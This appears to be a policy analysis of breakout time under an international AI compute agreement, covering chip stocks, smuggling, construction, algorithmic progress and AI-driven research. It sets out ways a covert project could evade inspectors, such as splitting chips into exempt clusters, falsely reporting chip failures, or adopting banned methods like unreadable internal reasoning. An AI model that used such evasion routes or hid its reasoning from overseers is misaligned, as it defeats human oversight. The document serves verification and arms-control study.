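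In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million to about 50 million by the end of 2026. This is slower than the 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Emberson had found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

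*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) uses Epoch AI's data to project about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. The projection starts from 20 million in August 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that the world had that many eight months earlier. From that earlier date, if the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it would reach 200 million H100e around the middle of 2028.

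More than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). China's share is much harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

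ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from April 2026 by a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to include both. It adds up four sources:

- about 460,000 H100e that China bought legally from foreign companies,
- 452,000 that it smuggled,
- 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, chiefly Huawei,
- just over a million that it rented abroad.

The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need for training and use, is nearly the same. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten.

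Later figures are higher. ServerNews's *China gets round US sanctions through the cloud* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's current stock at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply and counted about 1.2 million H100e of them in clusters large enough for advanced training. Together, these figures imply a total of around six million H100e.

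The table below applies the worked example to these stocks.

| Stock | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Date of estimate or stock | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, chips sold | 20 million | not given | end of 2025 | 17 hours |
| China, including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | April 2026 | 5 days |
| China, including rented chips (Institute for Progress) | 4.6 million | not given | October 2026 | 3 days |
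| Smuggled to China (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | through 2025 | 32 days |
| Smuggled to China (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | through 2025 | 22 days |

The times are lower limits, because no party could run all its chips as one machine at 40% of their speed. Even so, a shortage of chips would hardly slow an open breakout by the United States or China if the capability needed only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A country that could use a tenth of 2.8 million H100e would finish the run in under two months. Preparation, later training and testing would then take up most of its breakout time, and these are the parts analysts can measure least well.

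China's rented chips should not count fully towards its breakout capacity, because they are in other countries whose governments could cut off access. A US rule of November 2026 already requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the US government will enforce the rule consistently.

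### How long it takes to build a site

A party that wants to hide its training usually has to set up a new site, and this can take longer than the training. The best available figures are for data centres that companies built in the open. Finke uses two of these figures to set a notice period, four months for the fastest completed site and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Berg and Ho likewise give just over four months for xAI's Colossus, and say that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

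A larger site can lengthen breakout time because it takes longer to build. Suppose a party builds a site with 100,000 H100e in four months, trains for 145 days, and spends two months on later training and testing. Its breakout time is about 11 months. A gigawatt site would hold roughly 900,000 H100e, judging by the power that OpenAI's chips used at the end of 2025, and would finish the same run in 16 days. But it would take 12 months to build, so the breakout time would be between 14 and 15 months. The larger site is faster only for runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP.

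Secrecy would probably lengthen these construction times, because the builders could not order equipment freely or hire openly, and they would need a lot of electricity without an obvious explanation for it. Berg and Ho give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. With another 10% for cooling and other overheads, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. Newer chips need less electricity for the same computing power.

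Extra money speeds up the electricity supply less than any other part of construction. Power plants above three gigawatts have taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect a determined government to get power much faster by taking over existing or nearly finished plants. A covert project of 100,000 H100e would need only a small fraction of such a plant's output, so its need for power seems more likely to expose it than to delay it for years.

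A party can legally shorten set-up time by building halls and power connections for permitted work and leaving some of them empty. It could then move chips in once it decides to cheat. An agreement that restricts only training runs would allow all of this. Epoch AI assumes three months between the sale of a chip and its first use, which gives a rough idea of how long installation takes when a site is ready or nearly so. Finke notes that construction could become faster if the agreement applied to smaller data centres, because these are easier to build.

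### Keeping track of a growing stock

A covert project needs the same number of chips whether the world has many or few. One hundred thousand hidden H100e are 0.5% of a stock of 20 million but 0.05% of a stock of 200 million. To rule out a project of that size, inspectors would have to account for chips ten times as precisely with the larger stock.

If an accounting system's precision stays the same, the number of chips it can miss grows with the stock. A system that loses track of 1% of all chips misses 200,000 H100e out of 20 million, which is enough to finish the worked example's run in 72 days. If the stock is 200 million, it misses two million, and the run takes about a week.

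*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a second kind of accounting, which tracks how parties use the chips they have declared. Each data centre keeps a register of its work, which inspectors check, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The 350 million chip-hours in the worked example are about 0.2% of what 20 million H100e can deliver in a year, and 0.02% of what 200 million can. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult, and it probably gets harder as the stock grows, because the same run uses a smaller share of the total.

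Faster chips add to the problem because inspectors count chips, while breakout depends on computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* equates with two million H100e. At 2.5 H100e per chip, a party could assemble the example's 100,000 H100e from 40,000 of these chips, which is less than five days of Broadcom's shipments.

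The chips also don't have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, to let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips take part in a large run. Twenty such sites would supply the 100,000. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, since hidden data centres may be hard to find, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. If an agreement exempted clusters of up to 760 H100e, the threshold in the US rental rule, a party could reach the same total with about 130 exempt clusters.

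Outside estimates are far less precise than they need to be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The range for Google's own chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a gap 14 times the size of the hypothetical covert project. The H100e figures are also based on manufacturers' advertised speeds. ChinaTalk warns that no outsider has established how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, and those chips supply about 700,000 of the H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Inspectors with access to factories and data centres could make far better estimates, but they would have to create the inventory themselves.

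Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing under existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reports for nearly 300,000 H100e that reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and puts the likely total at 660,000. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single criminal case, in which prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of planning to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The additional 72,000 H100e would supply most of a 100,000-chip project.

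This record is only a partial guide to how a treaty would work, because export controls have put no inspectors in Chinese data centres and have not obliged the Chinese government to declare smuggled chips. But an agreement would start with several hundred thousand H100e, or more than a million, whose location other governments do not know. If China could quietly gather enough of these chips, it would not have to divert any declared ones. It is uncertain how well they would work together, because they probably belong to many different owners and Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips.

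### Freezing, destroying or expanding the stock

An agreement can forbid parties from adding to their stocks of chips, require them to destroy some of the chips they have, or let stocks grow and restrict only how parties use them. Finke's cap on training compute, on its own, leaves parties free to keep buying chips.

The table uses the example of a party that has declared two million H100e in a world with 20 million, and has hidden another 100,000. It shows the position under a freeze, after all parties destroy 90% of their declared chips, and after a tenfold expansion.

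| | Freeze | Destruction of 90% | Tenfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 20 million | 2 million | 200 million |
| The party's declared stock | 2 million | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on declared chips | 7 days | 72 days | 17 hours |
| Same run on the hidden chips | 145 days | 145 days | 145 days |
| Hidden chips as a share of the world stock | 0.5% | 5% | 0.05% |

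A freeze stops open breakout from getting shorter through added chips. It also gives inspectors a simple rule, since any new AI chip leaving a factory would be a violation unless it replaced an old one. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, because parties could falsely report failures to get replacements. Epoch AI can largely ignore worn-out chips in its estimates because new sales far outnumber them, but under a freeze they would become the main change in the stock. If a tenth of 20 million H100e were reported as failed each year, and one in twenty of those reports were false, a party or group of parties could build up 100,000 extra H100e in a year.

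Delaying a freeze also shortens the training time on declared chips. At the current growth rate, a year's delay leaves 2.6 times as many chips in place and divides that time by 2.6.

Destroying chips lengthens open breakout, but only very deep cuts make much difference. For the example run to take a year, a party could keep only about 40,000 H100e. China would have to destroy almost 99% of the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's estimate, and the United States more than 99% of its much larger stock. If the capability needed 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a party could keep four million H100e and still need a year. China would then have to destroy few of its chips or none, depending on which estimate of its stock is right, and a freeze would lengthen its breakout time nearly as much as destruction. The choice between a freeze and destruction therefore depends heavily on how much compute the capability needs, which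 nobody knows.

Destruction also makes an incomplete first declaration more serious. The hidden 100,000 chips in the table equal a twentieth of the party's declared stock before the cuts and half of it afterwards. A rival that started with the same declared stock and honestly destroyed 90% of it would have a much smaller advantage over the covert project than before. Inspectors could watch the remaining chips more easily, but this would not help them find chips missing from the original count.

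Letting the stock of chips expand limits breakout the least. A party that starts with 100,000 declared H100e and grows at 2.6 times a year has about 1.76 million after three years, and its training time falls from 145 days to eight. The problem of accounting for chips grows at the same pace, and the researcher Tom Davidson has warned separately about the computing power that would accumulate during a pause. Governments may still prefer expansion because chips have many lawful uses. OpenAI alone uses its chips to serve around a billion people. A large stock also lets compliant parties restart their own development quickly if someone cheats, but this doesn't help if they fear the capability itself.

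Parties could also allow growth only in chips that are poor at training. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with US export rules, is a partial precedent. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, which Nvidia sold in other markets at the time, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running existing models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before US restrictions stopped the sales in 2025. Together, those chips still amount to roughly 224,000 H100e, enough to finish the example run in about 65 days if they also ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

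## How better algorithms shorten breakout

The computation needed for a dangerous capability falls as developers find better training methods and better data. If it falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

FLOP needed = original FLOP ÷ gᵗ.

In the running example, the hidden site of 100,000 H100e needs 145 days for its run. Two years later, the same site needs 16 days if g is 3 (145 ÷ 9) and four days if g is 6 (145 ÷ 36). Researchers call this fall in the compute needed algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it.

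Better algorithms shorten only the run itself. If a party still spends four months building the site and two months on later training and testing, its breakout time would fall from about 11 months to six and a half at g = 3, and no value of g would bring it below six. But the party could also use the saving to build a smaller site. After two years, about 11,000 chips could finish the run in 145 days at g = 3, and about 2,800 at g = 6. These sites would draw roughly 15 and 4 megawatts instead of 140. Better algorithms can therefore lengthen detection time as well as shorten breakout time.

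### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They took a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and amount of training text. They let both quantities count for more each year, as if later models were larger and had seen more text than they really had, and fitted the yearly growth to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gives a g of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rounds to 2 to 6.

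One of the study's authors has since become less sure of its estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives an interval of 1.5 to 64, using updated data. He also concedes that the study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

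C = k · ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Measurements on three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

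The range around that figure is 1 to 50, largely because k differs among the three families. Two of them give a g of 4 or 5. The third, Llama 3.1, gained less from extra compute, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to methods and gives a g of 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached the score so far, and measures how fast this minimum fell. The median across scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average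 is about 60-fold. The data are very noisy. Individual results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two models. The author's best guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that its high figures came from two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The author removed both and still got 16× to 44× per year, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, so they need less training compute for a given score but more compute for each answer. The author thinks this matters little for dangerous uses, since running a model for a single harmful task usually takes little compute.

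### Catch-up and frontier progress

MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how far better methods advance the most capable models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure, because doing so requires estimating what developers would have achieved with today's compute and older methods.

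Later developers can catch up faster because they know that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the first developer reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar contrast in 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, greater training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Well below the frontier, methods mattered far more. The smallest training run a major developer could use to reach a fixed, fairly low score shrank 50-fold in little more than two years, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold.

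The rate that applies to a violator depends on how advanced AI was when the parties stopped development. If a model with the dangerous capability already exists, and the violator can copy its methods or train on its output, the catch-up rate is the better guide. If everyone stopped well short of the capability, the violator has no such model to learn from, and distillation alone will not take it beyond the best existing model. A trailing country would probably catch up to its rival quickly, then progress more slowly. This is a reason to stop development early and to guard the strongest existing models.

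### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small model and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

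Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, its advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the models were trained to a higher standard. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the measured gains come to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. This figure is also fragile, because it extends the result to runs about a hundred thousand times larger than the largest LSTM runs.

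Two papers from the autumn of 2026 also give low figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. They expect larger models to gain more from design than theirs did, and they did not study synthetic training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.22, based on the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

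The second figure concerns the cost of running models. Breakout depends on the cost of training them, so the figure doesn't support the original 3. More generally, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that several estimates of 3 to 4 measure different things. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 when training after the main run is included.

| Source | Estimate of g | Stated uncertainty | 145-day run after two years |
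|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 59 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | not given | 33 days |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 | 1.8–6.3 | 16 days |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 | 1–50 | 4 days |
| Epoch AI | about 10 | 2–50 | 35 hours |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16–60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 | 1 to 14 hours |

The low figures at the top come from small experiments that leave out much of what developers now do, so they are weak grounds for reassurance. If a negotiator plans for a g of 3 and the actual value is 10, after two years they will have misjudged the length of the run by a factor of 11.

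### Whether progress would continue under an agreement

The estimates come from years in which developers kept buying chips and faced few limits on research, and an agreement would change both. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Some methods help only in large runs, and researchers who cannot do such runs may never identify them. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 found that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large ones.

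*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this as

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so a freeze on compute would eventually stop progress altogether. The protection against a violator is weaker than this suggests. A hidden run far above the legal limit could collect gains that are out of reach for everyone who complies. The violator would still have to find out which methods work at that size, and might waste a run or two doing so.

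There are also reasons to expect progress to continue. The same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A lasting limit could lead them to look for methods that work in small runs. Some useful research can already be done on small machines. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about seven hours. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. AI systems that do research could speed up progress further.

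A violator may not need any new research. An author at the AI Futures Project proposes that parties ban methods that make AI harder to oversee and use extra compute to make up for the lost efficiency. One candidate is a model that reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read, instead of in text. Everyone would know the banned method, and a covert project could adopt it on the first day. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor B, the run in the example takes

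145 days ÷ (B × gᵗ).

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much compute in the main training run. A banned method with that large an effect would cut the hidden run to two weeks immediately, and to five days after a year at g = 3. Compliant parties could adopt the method too, but this helps only if restarting their own development is a useful response. Breakout estimates should therefore assume the best known methods, even if the agreement bans them.

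### Lowering the thresholds

If the cap stayed fixed, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six years at g = 3, or in three and a half years at g = 6. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. To allow for algorithmic progress, it lets the parties change both thresholds. To keep the capability of the largest lawful run constant, the parties would have to lower the ban threshold to 10²² FLOP after about four years at g = 3, or two and a half at g = 6. Each reduction would forbid more ordinary research and commercial work.

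Lower caps also require inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. The draft allows up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100e running at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The cap would fall below that level after about 18 months at g = 3 or 11 months at g = 6, and from then on an exempt cluster could exceed it unobserved within a year. Lowering the cap does not slow a project that ignores it, so the parties would also have to lower the exemption. Barnett expects controls on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

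### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow g. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

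But research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Scientists could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse access to classified programmes, even those that break no rules. The restrictions would also hold back useful work, since a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train often makes harmless ones cheaper too. And they cannot recover methods that have already spread. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

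### Keeping algorithms secret

Parties could let research continue and try to stop covert projects from learning the results. Companies already keep some methods secret. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of the efficiency gains at a fixed capability to proprietary techniques. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that such secrecy could slow trailing developers considerably.

The AI Futures author has estimated how much progress covert projects could obtain and use at three levels of secrecy. Under total research transparency, developers publish their training code and algorithms and protect only model weights and some data. Under filtered transparency, selected researchers and auditors work in long-term isolation and release information that the parties agree is relevant to safety. Under algorithmic security, almost nothing leaves the isolated group.

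| | Total transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic and data progress that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Model weights that leak | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All progress that leaks | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Safety-relevant information available to the wider world | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 145-day run after two years at g = 6 | 13 days | 27 days | 88 days |

The third row weights the two rows above it equally because the author assumes that algorithms and training compute each contribute half of all progress. The published table labels the first row as the share defended, but its totals are correct only if this is the share that leaks. The last row is an illustration for a project that makes no discoveries of its own. It multiplies the exponent in gᵗ by the first row's percentages, so obtaining 67% of two years' progress gives a gain of 6^(2 × 0.67), or about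 11 times.

These percentages are one person's judgement, but they show the drawbacks of secrecy. The strictest level would prevent outside experts from checking whether the permitted AI is safe, and would concentrate that knowledge in a small group. The author prefers openness, and would let the parties keep adding monitored chips, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. That choice depends on algorithms improving slowly, and on covert projects being either small or likely to be caught. Even the strictest secrecy cannot hide methods that were public before the agreement.

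## When AI systems speed up the violator's research

A covert project can develop its own methods instead of relying on ones that leak from elsewhere, and AI systems can do a growing share of that research. One safeguard against secret research is that few people are able to advance the most capable models. AI systems that are good at research weaken this safeguard because a project that has them needs fewer human researchers. They also make breakout time harder to estimate, since the violator's research may speed up during the project.

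### The research feedback loop

Suppose the hidden site of 100,000 H100e starts with a copy of a lawful model that can write code and run experiments. The project can then improve its AI without adding a single chip:

1. Many copies of the model propose changes to the training method, try them in small runs and keep those that work.
2. The project trains a new model with the improved method. The chips perform as many operations as before, but the model is more capable.
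3. Copies of the new model take over the research and find the next improvement sooner.
4. The project trains again with that improvement, and the cycle repeats.

In an earlier framework published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson describes the gain as "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Counting the project's chips would measure only the physical compute.

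In each turn of the loop, the project must divide its chips between running its AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. At that ratio, the hidden site would run experiments for about three and a half years on the same chips it uses for its 145-day training run. A project can avoid most of this work by copying known methods, unless it depends on its own discoveries.

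Training time also limits the speed of the feedback loop. A site that needs 145 days for a full run can finish only two in a year, unless it trains smaller models or continues training an existing one. With 20 million H100e, the same run takes 17 hours.

### When the gains compound

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much harder each discovery makes the next one. The condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is

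effect of past discoveries + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first term covers research without AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first, and steady progress then requires more and more researchers. The product in brackets is what the AI loop adds. If the total exceeds 1, efficiency grows faster and faster even with a fixed number of people and chips. If the total is below 1, the gains fade unless the project adds more people or chips.

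The table shows what this means for a project whose first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, if the total stays constant.

| Total effect | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 47 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 19% shorter | 21 months | 28 months |

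Whether the project is above or below 1 matters fairly little for modest gains but enormously for very large ones. This unknown therefore matters more for an agreement that halts development far short of the dangerous capability.

The total is unlikely to stay constant, because AI may improve some parts of training and not others. If a run spends half its compute on a step that AI can optimise and half on one that it cannot, even a perfect solution to the first step only doubles overall efficiency. Some steps also have a natural ceiling. For example, chips that already run at half their maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Such limits would make an acceleration temporary.

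A shortage of experimental compute could have the same effect. If AI researchers produce ideas ten times as fast but the project can test no more of them than before, most of the extra ideas are wasted. It is unclear to what extent better researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and the paper cites only one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive. Companies can ease the shortage by selling their AI and buying more chips with the revenue, but a hidden project can hardly do that.

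AI might also advance quickly only at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. This would limit the effect on the wider economy, but it may not protect the parties to an agreement, because breaking into a computer network also has a clear test of success.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a rough calculation with three quantities:

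return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The points are units on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale by Ho and colleagues. The calculation assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

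Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of the productivity gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it is probably strengthening.

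That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop, at 9%, would already pass it. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57, the threshold rises to 37%. The 9% figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments.

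As a cross-check, the paper's figures imply that one more point of capability is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies of an AI researcher. Even at 35%, the loop would pass the 15% threshold only once running AI researchers made up about half of all research spending, and no company publishes that share.

In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The result is weak evidence that the loop was not compounding in 2026, and it is no evidence about 2028.

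More direct evidence comes mostly from the companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction under a person's supervision. Claude was a collaborator or leader in at least 90% of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people. Anthropic compiled these figures from its own records, including staff messages.

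Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work AI does, and AI's effect on speed could be much smaller. If AI did 26% of the existing work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that AI makes the company's research significantly faster, but that the company does not yet believe AI has doubled its speed.

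Staff can feel four times as productive even when the total speed-up is less than twofold, because the slowest step limits the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic. A covert project could review code less carefully and accept more mistakes, so a company's speed-up may understate what a reckless violator would achieve.

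OpenAI's figures show that its researchers' use of AI is growing rapidly. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from its September report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI is unlikely to spend this much on tools that don't help, but these figures don't measure how many discoveries result.

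Tests of AI research ability have had mixed results. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models from 2025. But in a METR test described by The Decoder, six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 made only small contributions to speeding up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times as fast, and people had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement.

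*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI systems that speed up research to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, a violator's gains depend on how many easy improvements remain. An agreement that halts lawful research early leaves more of them for a covert project to find, although the project also has weaker AI to find them with.

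Governments would have trouble checking from outside how much AI is speeding up a violator's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. That evidence can also be misleading. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that staff surveys used for this purpose are hard to calibrate. It adds that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it, so inspectors who wait for full automation would raise the alarm too late.

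### Davidson's "dry tinder" argument

If a violator can turn chips into research, the chips that everyone installs during a pause become more dangerous. Davidson made this argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), which criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, both countries would halt software progress just before AI systems could take over AI research, but would keep adding monitored chips. Davidson compares the chips to dry wood that people pile up inside a city while they hold a fire at its gates.

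His argument has four premises:

- software progress stops around 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing,
- the stock grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040,
- each tenfold increase in chips makes the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast,
- without the deal, the takeoff would have lasted a year.

If the deal collapsed in 2033, the takeoff would therefore be 25 times as fast and last about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and last a day or less.

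The multiplication is correct. Each tenfold increase gives a factor of 5, so two give 25, which shortens a year to 15 days, and four give 625, which shortens it to 14 hours. The growth figures come from the AI Futures Project, which expects the stock to grow about fivefold a year until the end of 2033 and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Across that range, the takeoff in 2040 would last between five hours and a day and a half.

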